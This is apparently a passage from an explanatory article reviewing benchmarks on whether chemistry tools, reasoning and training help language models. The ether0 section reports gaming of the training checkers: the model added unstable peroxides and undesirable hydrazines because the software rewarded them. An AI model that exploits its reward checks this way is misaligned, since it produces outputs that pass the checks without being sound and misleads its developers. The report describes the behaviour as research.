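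The exception was Claude on SciBench, where tools raised its score from 60.7% to 65.9%. SciBench consists of numerical problems, and the team credits the gain to Claude's frequent use of Python for calculations. But Python helps only if the model sets up the calculation correctly, and GPT-4o, which had the same tool, slipped from 60.7% to 60.1%. On questions from one of SciBench's four sources, Claude gained 11 points with tools and GPT-4o lost seven.

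### Why did the exam scores fall?

The Ohio State team had a chemist, helped by two doctoral students, classify the mistakes that GPT-4o made in ChemToolAgent. On the specialised tasks, the tools caused 101 of the 102 errors, mostly because a neural network made a wrong prediction. In the other case, the agent typed the label "SMILES:" in front of a molecule and the tool rejected it. The quality of the predictors therefore limited performance on these tasks, and a better language model could have raised the scores only by noticing when a predictor was wrong.

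On MMLU-Chemistry, over 90% of the 64 errors were reasoning errors, usually a mistake partway through a sound method. One question asked what remains after one gram of rubidium reacts with one gram of bromine. The agent used Python to calculate correctly that there were 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. It then worked out that the rubidium needed 0.00585 moles of bromine, less than was present, but still concluded that the bromine would run out first. In another case, it called no tool, explained why one option was false, and then chose that option.

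This analysis cannot show that the tools caused the errors, because the team classified only the agent's failures. GPT-4o also makes reasoning errors without tools, though it cannot make tool errors. Counting the same kinds of errors in GPT-4o's unaided answers would have shown which became more common with tools.

One of the team's two explanations for the lower scores is that tool outputs can be wrong or can conflict with what the model knows. For example, when asked which of fluorine, silicon, oxygen and calcium has the lowest electron affinity, the agent began by recalling the trend in the periodic table. A web search then returned silicon, and the agent gave that answer instead of the correct one, calcium. But wrong outputs alone explain only part of the loss, because at most six of the 64 errors fell outside the reasoning category, while GPT-4o's score dropped by about 20 answers over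 three runs. Accurate outputs can also lead to reasoning errors if the model handles them badly, and *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) found that even leading models could handle them better.

The other explanation is that the loop increases the model's "cognitive load". The model has to understand the question, choose tools, format commands and interpret results, all in a longer and more cluttered context. The team's experiment with worked examples supports this. Each prompt included five solved questions. The unaided models saw ordinary written solutions, and the agents saw solutions that used tools. The examples changed the unaided models' scores by less than two points. In ChemToolAgent, however, GPT-4o rose from 71.0% to 75.7% and Claude from 70.0% to 82.9%, the highest score in the experiment. GPT-4o's loss from tools shrank to 3.3 points, and Claude's turned into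 a gain of 4.3. Both versions saw the same five questions, so the extra improvement probably came from seeing how to use the tools, which suggests that the scaffold caused much of the original loss.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, measured the cost of the loop more directly, although on school arithmetic instead of chemistry. They took word problems, added irrelevant but plausible sentences, and changed one part of the set-up at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% of the problems by reasoning in plain text. Its score fell to 86.8% when it had to write in the format used for tool calls but had no tools. It dropped to 48.8% when the model ran the full loop with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, and recovered to 76.6% with a working one. The loss of 14.1 points from adding a calculator therefore breaks down as

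−4.0 (format) − 37.9 (loop) + 27.8 (calculation) = −14.1.

The dummy calculator probably confused the model, which would exaggerate both the harm from the loop and the benefit of the real calculator. The overall loss doesn't depend on the dummy, and it was larger, at 17.8 points, on the original problems without the irrelevant sentences. In another condition, the calculator returned the right answer to the whole problem. GPT-4.1-mini then scored 82.2%, still below its score with no tools, so it sometimes had the answer in its context and failed to report it.

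The calculator added little because the model could already do the sums. GPT-4.1-mini solved 95% of the problems that the working calculator appeared to help it solve without using any tools at all. On a second set of questions that required searching and reading passages, tools lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues tested small or older models, so their figures do not apply to current ones, but the same reasoning fits ChemToolAgent's exam results. GPT-4o already had most of the knowledge the exam questions required, so the tools added little, and the loop still caused it to get some answers wrong.

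### Questions that need a simulator

Tools should help more when a model cannot do the calculation without them. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. PHREEQC is a program that calculates which substances dissolve in water, which minerals form and how acidic the solution becomes. A typical question describes a mineral in contact with water of a given composition and asks for the resulting pH or the concentration of one dissolved substance. The four options are all numerically plausible, so a rough estimate is rarely enough.

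To use the simulator, the agent had to write an input file, run PHREEQC, find the relevant number in the output and submit a letter as its answer, within 24 steps. The output could be more than 800,000 characters long, and the team compared two ways of presenting it. In one, the agent received a table of contents and chose which sections to open. In the other, the output went directly into the context, with the middle cut if it exceeded 100,000 characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

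| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Simulator, table of contents | Simulator, direct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5 | 40.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

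The direct answers scored not much better than the 31.5% that always choosing A would get. Longer reasoning changed the scores by between −4 and +8 points. This was a weak test of reasoning for most of the models, because GPT-5.4 wrote only about 280 tokens per question and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1,100. Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced about 26,000 tokens per question, including its internal thinking, and still reached only 40.5%. This is stronger evidence that these questions require a calculation the models couldn't carry out in text.

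With the PHREEQC simulator, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 42.0% to 83.5%. A geochemist reviewed the 55 errors that GPT-5.4 still made with the simulator and found that 33 came from simulations the model had confidently set up wrongly. In another 12, the right answer was in the output but the model didn't use it. PHREEQC failed to run in only three cases. Most of these errors therefore came from the model's chemical modelling or reading rather than from the simulator.

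Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score fell from 40.5% to 23.5% with the table of contents because the model ran out of steps. It typically opened nine sections per question, and on 117 of the 200 questions it reached the 24-step limit without answering. With the output placed directly in its context, it typically needed two such calls, ran out of steps on 57 questions and scored 47.0%. When it submitted a readable answer, it was right more than 90% of the time under both formats. Although those were probably the easier questions, this accuracy still shows that the table of contents hurt Gemini mainly by stopping it from finishing. Both runs used the same simulator and underlying model, so an evaluator who tried only one format would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether tools help this model.

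### Answers kept, gained and lost

Zhang and colleagues also counted the correct answers each model kept, gained and lost when it received the simulator. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 84 of the 200 questions correctly without tools. With the simulator and the table of contents, it kept 70 of those correct answers, a retention rate of 83.3%, and lost 14. It also correctly answered 97 of the 116 questions it had previously got wrong, which brought its total to 167, or 83.5%.

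Every model in this comparison got some questions wrong with tools that it had answered correctly without them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding tools is never purely a gain, and that the agent loop makes weaker models fail questions they are able to answer. The first conclusion follows from the counts, but the second holds only if the earlier correct answers reflected real ability, and with four options, many of them were lucky guesses. Suppose that Opus knew a fraction *k* of the answers and guessed the rest at random. Then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.42, which gives *k* ≈ 0.23. On this rough model, Opus knew about 45 answers and guessed another 39 correctly, and getting those 39 wrong with tools would not show a loss of ability.

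Opus failed on 16.5% of all questions when it had the simulator. If success with the simulator were unrelated to success without it, Opus would also fail on 16.5% of the 84 questions it got right without the simulator, a loss of about 14 questions. It actually lost 14. The last column of the table gives this expected loss for each model.

| Model | Right without tools | Kept | Lost | Gained | Losses expected if unrelated |
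|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 70 | 14 | 97 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 64 | 10 | 104 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 35 | 19 | 110 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 31 | 24 | 77 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 46 | 32 | 62 | 36 |

Only GPT-5.4 lost clearly more answers than expected, with four more losses. Chance variation between runs also adds apparent losses and gains, even when the setup is identical. Over four runs with the same simulator and output format, GPT-5.1 changed between right and wrong on 118 of the 200 questions. The low retention rates of the weaker models mostly reflect their high overall failure rates with the simulator.

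The exam results are better evidence that tools can make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right. GPT-4o scored 80.5% on MMLU-Chemistry, where most questions have ten options, so few of its correct answers can have been guesses. Its score fell by 9.5 points with tools, so it must have missed at least that share of questions after getting them right without tools, and it probably knew the answers to most of them.

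### The effect of the loop by itself

In the experiments above, the agent always had information or computing power that the model alone lacked. *MolQuest* (Han, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) came close to isolating the effect of the agent loop. In this benchmark, a model must work out the structure of an unknown molecule from laboratory measurements, mainly mass spectrometry, which gives the molecule's mass, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives information about the surroundings of its atoms. The 530 molecules come from the supporting data of recent papers, and an answer counts only if the structure is exactly right.

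In the baseline condition, the model receives all the spectra at once and answers in a single response. In the agent condition, it starts with an unknown sample and requests measurements from 14 simulated instruments, each at a notional cost, until it decides to answer. The agent gets no spectrum that the baseline lacks, and it may see fewer if it stops early.

Across 12 models, the average effect of running as an agent was close to zero, but some models' scores changed substantially. Qwen3 Max rose from 4.7% in the baseline to 15.3% as an agent, while Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 20.6% to 11.3%. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest agent score, stayed at about 51%. Han and colleagues suggest that the agent loop helps some models by breaking the problem into steps and exposes poor planning in others.

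All six models that scored below 20% in the baseline improved as agents. Of the six that scored above 20%, five got worse and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. The pattern is clearest in DeepSeek V3.2, which rose from 5.7% to 11.3% as an agent without extended thinking but fell from 20.4% to 16.6% with extended thinking. The agent loop may have prompted the version without extended thinking to reason in stages, which the other version already did.

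Stopping early is another likely cause of the losses. Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 3.9 rounds, one of the lowest figures, and Han and colleagues attribute its errors partly to answering before it had enough NMR data. Its proposed structures matched the molecular formula 75% of the time in the baseline and 49% as an agent. Since the instructions attached a cost to each measurement, some of this loss may come from the model taking fewer measurements to limit cost, rather than from an inability to combine evidence.

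### Newer models and better scaffolds

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and developers have since trained models much more heavily on tool use. Newer models still gain from tools on specialised tasks. In *Crucible* (late 2026), Liu and colleagues found that stronger models benefit more from tool access. *ReTRACE* (2026) describes a retrosynthesis agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Its developers removed one group of tools at a time and tested each version on about 190 target molecules. Removing the predictor that suggests single reaction steps lowered performance the most, because the model alone didn't propose a wide enough range of candidate reactions. Removing the tools that analyse molecular structure lowered scores by 3.2 to 9.5 points, but with so few targets the developers could not rule out chance.

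Tools have also continued to hurt some weaker models. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of life-science images that include molecular structures, reports that Claude Opus 5 rose from 24.4% to 64.2% with software tools, whereas the overall score of GLM-4.6V, an older model, fell. Claude's gain required 182 times as many tokens, so part of it may come from working longer on each problem rather than from the tools.

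An agent that makes more tool calls is not necessarily doing better. In *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026), agents had to look up suppliers' quotes to work out what a reaction would cost. Models that made almost no tool calls scored near zero, yet most leading models made more calls in failed attempts than in successful ones. These agents often queried suppliers repeatedly without getting a usable price. GPT-5, by contrast, made about 14% fewer calls when it failed.

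The scaffold can still change a strong model's score by as much as a new model generation might. On 50 of the PHREEQC questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% in the team's scaffold and 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Half of Claude Code's 20 failures hit a time or turn limit before giving an answer. GPT-5.4 scored higher in OpenAI's Codex (86%) than in the team's scaffold (72%), although Codex also used a different reasoning setting.

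An awkward scaffold may hurt one model's performance without affecting a stronger model's. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared ChemCrow's scaffold with a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls on chemistry tasks that need two to seven rounds of tool use. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in both, with 73.5% in ChemCrow and 72.8% in the plain loop. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 11 points lower in ChemCrow, with 35.5% compared to 46.8% in the plain loop.

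None of these 2026 experiments uses current models to repeat ChemToolAgent's comparison on exam questions. The worked examples suggest that better scaffolds would remove much of the loss, and training on tool use may have had a similar effect. MolQuest is a reason for caution, because in early 2026 its loop still lowered the scores of several models that did comparatively well when given all the evidence at once.

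## Have reasoning models learned to do what tools were needed for?

In the ChemToolAgent tests, GPT-4o without tools could not name molecules from their SMILES and rarely predicted a reaction's product. Developers gave these tasks to software because language models failed at them. But GPT-4o answers almost immediately, whereas a reasoning model can first write thousands of tokens of reasoning. If this reasoning is enough for it to read a structure or name a molecule, comparisons based on older models overstate how much tools add today.

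### Reading and naming molecules without software

Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, tested this with ChemIQ, a benchmark of 816 short-answer questions in eight categories. Some questions only require reading SMILES: counting carbon atoms or rings, finding the shortest path between two atoms, or matching the atoms in two different strings for the same molecule. Others ask for a systematic name, a reaction product, the structure behind a set of NMR spectra, or a value for a new molecule worked out from seven related ones.

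Without tools, the reasoning models o3-mini (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and DeepSeek R1 answered between 50% and 57% of the questions correctly at their highest settings. GPT-4o and two other models that did not reason before answering got between 3% and 7% right.

Those models differ in more than their use of reasoning, so comparing o3-mini with itself at different levels of reasoning effort is more informative. At low, medium and high effort, it correctly named 10%, 18% and 29% of a sample of drug-like molecules and correctly predicted 36%, 51% and 56% of reaction products. GPT-4o scored 0% and 18% on the same two tasks. o3-mini's gains across effort levels came from reasoning for longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly improved across its three highest reasoning budgets, where it stopped using the extra tokens.

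The shortest-path questions suggest why writing out the reasoning helps. In aspirin's SMILES, CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, the path along the string from the first carbon to the carbon of the acid group crosses nine bonds, but the bond between the two ring atoms labelled 1 shortens it to five. A reasoning model can list the atoms and bonds in its context and then search the list, while a model that answers immediately has to find the shortcut without writing anything down. At high effort, o3-mini got 89% of these questions right when the strings were in canonical form, and GPT-4o got 11%. The summaries of o3-mini's reasoning fit this explanation, although such summaries may not show how a model reached its answer.

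The reasoning models scored between 29% and 44% on naming at their highest settings. Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that the program OPSIN could convert back into the right structure, which is more lenient than requiring the standard name. GPT-4o scored zero under the same rule, so the leniency doesn't explain the improvement.

The models also worked out structures from simulated NMR spectra. For molecules with up to ten atoms other than hydrogen, reasoning models found the right structure 73% to 94% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% for other models. With larger molecules and two-dimensional spectra, which show how atoms are connected, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 out of 50, including one with 25 atoms other than hydrogen. Real spectra contain noise and impurities, so the models would probably score lower in a laboratory.

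### What a code interpreter added

Runcie and colleagues also ran another OpenAI reasoning model, o4-mini, at medium effort with and without a code interpreter. Its score was 14 points higher with the interpreter, at 65.7% compared with 51.7%. For counting atoms, finding paths and matching atoms, o4-mini almost always used RDKit to compute the answer directly.

Its naming score also rose, from 17.5% to 27.5%, even though RDKit has no function for naming molecules. The model wrote code that printed each atom's number, its element and whether it belonged to an aromatic ring. It then composed the name from this list. The software read the SMILES string, but the model still had to apply the naming rules. A tool can therefore help with a task it can't complete, if the model can separate out a part for the tool to do.

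### Where the reading goes wrong

Unlike a program that reads SMILES correctly, the reasoning models did not get the same molecule from every valid string for it. When Runcie and colleagues replaced canonical strings with randomly ordered ones, o3-mini's accuracy on shortest paths fell by about 40%. Part of the 89% score came from a shortcut, because the canonical strings in this task always began at one of the two marked atoms and a model could often estimate the distance from the position of the other.

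At high effort, o3-mini also did worse on molecules with fused rings, which share a bond. It correctly named 39.2% of molecules without fused rings but only 9.1% of molecules with them. In a simpler test, it correctly numbered the positions on a single benzene or pyridine ring at least 80% of the time, but only about 20% of the time on the fused rings of naphthalene and quinoline. Fused rings have harder numbering rules, so misreading the structure doesn't fully explain this drop. Counting carbon atoms tests only reading, and even the best reasoning models scored between 74% and 92% on that task, which RDKit can do in one line of code.

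Answers also varied from run to run. Over five runs of the benchmark, o3-mini at high effort got 33% of the questions right every time, 38% only sometimes, and 29% never.

Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) examined these weaknesses more closely in *MolecularIQ*, using 5,111 questions that RDKit can answer exactly. They tested 38 open-weight models without tools. The best, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, scored 47.5% at high reasoning effort but only 26.5% at medium effort. A version with a sixth as many parameters scored 35.7% at high effort, so on these questions more reasoning helped more than a larger model. All of the ten best models did worse when the team rewrote the SMILES strings.

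The same experiment gives some evidence that models don't reach correct answers only through shortcuts. The team asked models to count a feature, such as the rings in a molecule, and separately to list the atoms that belong to it. A lucky guess or a remembered total would help only with the count. For about 80% of the features, the top models got both versions right or both wrong, which suggests that they usually found the atoms they were counting.

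### The same jobs in late 2026

Newer models can do much of this work without tools. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026), published in August 2026, presents a set of tests from Onepot AI, a company that runs an automated chemistry laboratory. Boiko was also the first author of the Coscientist paper. In one of the tests, ChemAbacus, models answer 800 questions without tools, each about a single molecule written as SMILES. Three of the eight question types need a fair amount of arithmetic: molecular weight, polar surface area and cLogP, an estimate of how strongly a compound prefers oil to water. The other five involve counting or identifying parts of the molecule. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for each group at low and high reasoning effort.

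| Model | Computational, low | Computational, high | Other, low | Other, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, with Opus 5 answering refused questions | 85.0 | 96.3 | 93.2 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.3 | 93.7 | 87.2 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.3 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 86.8 |

At low effort, both Claude entries did noticeably better on questions that needed little arithmetic, but this difference almost disappeared at high effort. Apparently, they could already work out how to find these properties and mainly needed higher effort to do the arithmetic. On its own, Fable 5 refused 75 of the 800 questions at high effort, mostly ones about large biological molecules. Counting those as wrong lowers its average over all eight question types from 96.4% to 87.5%.

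GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower because it counted hydrogen-bond donors correctly only about 65% of the time at every level of effort, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored at least 98%. Some chemists count the donor atoms and others count the hydrogens on them, so the new model may follow a different convention.

The marking is generous for the computational questions. A molecular weight counts as correct if it is within 1%, so an answer for a compound of 400 grams per mole could be off by three hydrogen atoms. A cLogP value can be off by one unit either way, which is a factor of ten in the partition coefficient. The molecules also come from ChEMBL, a public database that lists several of the same properties, so a model could have memorised some answers. But memory alone would not explain why accuracy on the calculations rises with reasoning effort.

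Models have also improved at interpreting spectra. In October 2026, *MolP2SBench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models without tools, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released the month before. Each question hides part of a small molecule, gives calculated data about the whole molecule, such as its infrared spectrum, and offers two to four possible completions. To check that the models were using the data, the team then replaced it with data for a different completion, which changed the correct answer, and kept the rest of the question the same. The score averages success before and after the swap, and guessing would score about 38%.

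GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% with infrared data and 80.0% with ultraviolet and visible absorption. With lists of NMR peaks, it scored 70.6% for hydrogen and 68.7% for carbon. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 55.2% and 58.1% on the same NMR questions, so the newer model gained 10 to 15 points without tools. NMR was harder partly because the data covered only the visible part of each molecule.

In one question, the hidden part made the molecule either an ether or an ester. An ester's carbonyl carbon gives a distinctive NMR signal, but here that carbon was in the hidden part, so the data did not include its signal. Given the ester's data, Claude Opus 5 chose the ether, citing the missing signal. GPT-6 Astra noted that the signal would be missing either way, looked at how strongly oxygen affected the visible carbons, and got both versions right. But the question still offered a short list of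 candidates, which a chemist with an unknown sample does not have.

### Problems with several steps

Single-molecule questions don't show whether a model can use these skills in a longer argument. For *ChemInsight* (2026), Hu, Zou and colleagues wrote 203 hard questions in 50 related sets, mostly in organic chemistry. The best of ten models, Gemini 3 Pro, earned 27.8% of the points, compared with 36.3% for human experts. The benchmark appeared in November 2026 but tested models from 2025, such as GPT-5, so the gap may have closed since.

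The breakdown by skill is more useful than the totals because it shows that reasoning helped with generating structures but not with explaining how structure affects properties. On the generation questions, Ling-1T, a model that does not reason first, earned 0.3% of the points, while Ring-1T, a reasoning model from the same developer, earned 5.1%. On the explanation questions, Ling-1T scored 32.0% and Ring-1T scored 31.8%.

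Hu and colleagues conclude that reading and writing SMILES is the main bottleneck, and report that scores on SMILES answers account for about 82% of the variation in total scores. That statistic is weaker evidence than it looks, because questions involving structure generation carry 172 of the 262 points and would dominate the total whatever caused the failures. A separate set of simple questions supports the conclusion better. Given a compound's common name, the models wrote its systematic name correctly 44.5% to 78.8% of the time but its SMILES only 29.4% to 56.6% of the time. Both answers specify the same structure, so the models often seem to have identified a structure that they couldn't write in SMILES. Chemical drawing software does both conversions almost perfectly.

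*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui et al., 2026) tested newer models, without tools or web search, on competition-style problems made up of linked questions. Models answered all the questions in one pass, one at a time using their own earlier answers, or one at a time with the correct answer to the preceding question supplied. Every model did worst when it had to solve the whole problem at once. When the figures were given as written descriptions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 46.5% on whole problems and 59.7% when given the correct earlier results. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, scored 61.5% and 61.7%, so in this text setting its errors came almost entirely from individual steps rather than from the length of the problem.

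GPT-5.6 Sol graded the written explanations, although it scored only 23% to 37% of the points when it attempted the problems itself. ChemCrow's GPT-4 grader had shown that it is risky to have a model grade problems it cannot solve. Guo and colleagues reduced that risk by giving the grader a detailed marking scheme and using a program to check structures and calculations.

They also tested an external vision model that converts the figures into text. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that had been working from written descriptions, rose from 23.5% to 52.0% on whole problems when it could call this tool. With the same tool, Claude Opus 5 fell from 61.5% to 46.2%. Opus had scored 53.8% when it looked at the figures itself, so it already read them better than the tool did. A developer who tested only GLM-5.2 could wrongly conclude that the tool would help Opus too.

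### Predicting what happens in a laboratory

Reading a structure is a matter of following rules, and so is most of the arithmetic in ChemAbacus. Whether a reaction will work under particular conditions also depends on facts that chemists have to discover by experiment. SynthBench, another part of onepot-Bench 0, tests this with unpublished results from Onepot's own laboratory, which no model could have memorised. (The third part tests whether models refuse dangerous requests.)

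Wang and colleagues took 80 reactions from each of eight classes, with equal numbers of successes and failures. They gave each language model the starting materials, target and conditions and asked whether the reaction succeeded, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65%, while Fable 5 averaged 62% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. Logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, scored 76% after training on the company's records. It beat every language model in seven of the eight classes. In the eighth, Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, only Opus 5 did better, scoring 70% to the regression's 68%.

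Longer reasoning did not help Opus 5, which averaged 65% at low effort, 64% at medium and 62% at high. These differences are small enough to be chance. On ChemAbacus, by contrast, the same model improved with effort.

The comparison is unequal in that only the regression had learned from the same laboratory's successes and failures. Some of its advantage may come from information about how that laboratory's equipment and procedures perform. But an agent could call such a predictor as a tool, so the gap is a reasonable estimate of how much access to local data would help.

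Most models outside the Claude family were also too optimistic. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50% on Suzuki couplings at every level of effort, which is what a model would get by predicting success every time. Such a model might still be able to rank reactions by how promising they are, which a yes-or-no score would not measure.

A second task removed this problem by showing the models two Suzuki reactions that differed only in the catalyst and asking which one had worked. No model did significantly better than chance. But with only 95 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a small advantage.

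### Training a model against chemistry software

Reasoning models learn to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In chemistry, that program can be the same software an agent would otherwise call as a tool, so training may build the tool's ability into the model's parameters.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model that reasons in ordinary language and answers with a molecule or a reaction, without calling any tools. Researchers at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, made it by training Mistral Small, a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters, on 640,730 chemistry problems.

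For each problem, the model writes several answers and a checker gives each one a reward *r*, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Each answer's advantage is then

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in a group of four is correct, its advantage is three times as large as the penalty for each wrong one. If all four are wrong, the team sets the advantages to zero and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. A model that always fails would therefore learn little, so the team first trained Mistral on about 14,000 worked examples from DeepSeek R1. R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many categories, so many of the examples had wrong answers, but they taught the model how to lay out its reasoning.

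The checker determines what the model can learn. To check a structure written from a systematic name, RDKit compares it with the known structure. In reaction prediction, the correct answer comes from a laboratory record and the software only tests whether two molecules are identical, so the model is learning from experiments rather than from the tool. In retrosynthesis, a proposed reaction earned a reward if the starting materials were for sale and the Molecular Transformer, a neural network for predicting reactions, predicted that they would give the target. This meant ether0 was learning to propose reactions that the Molecular Transformer would accept, including where that network was wrong.

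On reaction prediction, ether0 scored 70% after training on 46,000 reactions, while the Molecular Transformer, trained on nearly 480,000 reactions from patents, scored 64.1% on the same test. The Molecular Transformer never exceeded 30% when retrained on ether0's smaller dataset. A model without tools therefore outperformed the kind of specialised predictor that ChemCrow had to call. However, the comparison favoured ether0 because the test reactions came from the same database as its training examples, and its base model, Mistral, had already learned some chemistry from general text.

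The gains were smaller on tasks without a good checker. For properties such as toxicity and smell, the team used a far smaller set of multiple-choice questions based on measurements. On these, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1, which had no such training.

The model also learned to exploit the checkers. When a question specified how many oxygen atoms a molecule should have, early versions added peroxides, which are often unstable, to reach that number. When asked to make a molecule more soluble, they attached hydrazines, a group that chemists usually avoid in drugs. Both tricks satisfied the software, so Narayanan and colleagues had to add a check that rejected any molecule containing a ring or a local group of atoms not found in known compounds. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) describes a later method that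 also uses RDKit's checks as rewards. These include thresholds for how drug-like a molecule is, and a model could exploit any such threshold in the same way.

Ether0 gained only narrow skills. In Bartmann and colleagues' test of reading structures, it scored 6.5% overall, below the Mistral model it was built from. The score was low partly because ether0 had learned to answer with molecules and most of the questions called for numbers. But even on writing a molecule that met given conditions, a task that resembles its training, it scored 17.5%, while the smaller GPT-OSS model, with no special training in chemistry, scored 32.1% at medium effort. Ether0 had also lost Mistral's ability to hold a conversation, and its training did not include tool calls, unlike Mistral's.

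Training a model against a software tool gives it some of the tool's ability, but the model learns to produce answers that the tool would accept on problems like those it practised. RDKit applies the same rules to every molecule, and ether0 did not learn those rules in a form it could use on other kinds of problems. The strong ChemAbacus scores show that broader training can produce a more general skill, but not how much of that training involved chemistry software.

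### What still needs a tool

The best models of late 2026 have largely learned to read ordinary structures, count their parts and estimate simple properties without tools. Software is still worth using for these jobs because it is exact and costs almost nothing. Claude Opus 5 at high effort averaged 95.9% on ChemAbacus at about nine cents a question. If a plan depends on reading 20 structures and each reading has a 96% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%, assuming independent errors. An agent can avoid these errors by calling RDKit once per molecule.

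Models can now often name complicated molecules, write new structures in SMILES and interpret spectra, but not dependably. For some of these tasks, a tool can check the model's answer. A model can propose a name, have OPSIN turn it back into a structure, compare that with the original and try again if they differ. Across the five ChemIQ runs, o3-mini got 71% of the questions right at least once, so retrying with a perfect checker could have raised its score to that level, well above what it achieved in a single run. The other 29% would require a better model or a tool that does the work itself.

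Reasoning cannot supply a measurement that is in neither the model's parameters nor its context. A model can't determine today's price for a reagent, or whether an untested catalyst works with a particular pair of molecules, by reasoning longer. SynthBench suggests that current models can't estimate very well whether the catalyst will work, either. Longer reasoning also couldn't replace the PHREEQC simulator. Training could still move part of this work into the model. For example, a company could train a language model on its own reaction records, and the model might then match the logistic regression without calling it. But someone would have to run those reactions first, and new kinds of chemistry would need new experiments.

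## Can tools make up for a weaker model?

Chemistry software still does things that reasoning can't, so a weaker model with good tools might do as well as a much stronger model without them. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this with Crucible, a benchmark with 1,078 tasks and 75 chemistry tools. They ran 14 open-weight models on the tasks, both with the tools and with all tool calls disabled.

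The tasks fall into 12 families that cover a chemistry project from start to finish. Agents design molecules, plan syntheses, turn written procedures into structured protocols, choose reaction conditions, calculate energies and identify compounds from instrument data. Agents score between 0 and 1 on each task, and the table gives the average over all tasks.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain |
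|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.148 | 0.302 | 0.154 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.153 | 0.306 | 0.153 |
| Ling-3.0-Flash | 0.183 | 0.380 | 0.197 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.194 | 0.389 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.162 | 0.401 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.129 | 0.404 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.181 | 0.450 | 0.269 |
| Hy3-295B | 0.211 | 0.458 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.220 | 0.469 | 0.249 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.195 | 0.509 | 0.314 |
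| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.220 | 0.527 | 0.307 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.242 | 0.531 | 0.289 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.212 | 0.540 | 0.328 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.239 | 0.545 | 0.306 |

Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had the lowest score with tools, 0.302, but this was still higher than the best score without tools, 0.242. A toolkit can therefore more than make up for a weaker model if the stronger model has no tools. But tools also widened the gap between the best and worst scores, from 0.113 to 0.243.

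Models that score higher without tools tend to gain more from them, with a correlation of about 0.57, but there are exceptions. Gemma-4-26B had the lowest score without tools, yet it had the sixth-largest gain and outscored five other models when all of them used tools. Liu and colleagues also conclude that stronger models benefit more, because the models that scored highest with tools had the largest gains. That pattern is partly arithmetic, since a higher score with tools makes the gain larger, so it is fairer to compare gains with scores without tools.

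### The four scores worked out

Taking Nemotron-3.5-Lightning as the weaker model and GLM-5.3 as the stronger, the four scores are W₀ = 0.148, W₁ = 0.302, S₀ = 0.239 and S₁ = 0.545. Then:

- tool gain: T(W) = 0.302 − 0.148 = 0.154, and T(S) = 0.545 − 0.239 = 0.306
- model gain: M(0) = 0.239 − 0.148 = 0.091, and M(1) = 0.545 − 0.302 = 0.243
- interaction: I = 0.306 − 0.154 = 0.243 − 0.091 = 0.152

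Switching from Nemotron without tools to GLM-5.3 with tools adds 0.397 in total. The share of that gain attributed to the tools depends on whether they are added before or after the model is changed.

| Order | Credit to tools | Credit to model |
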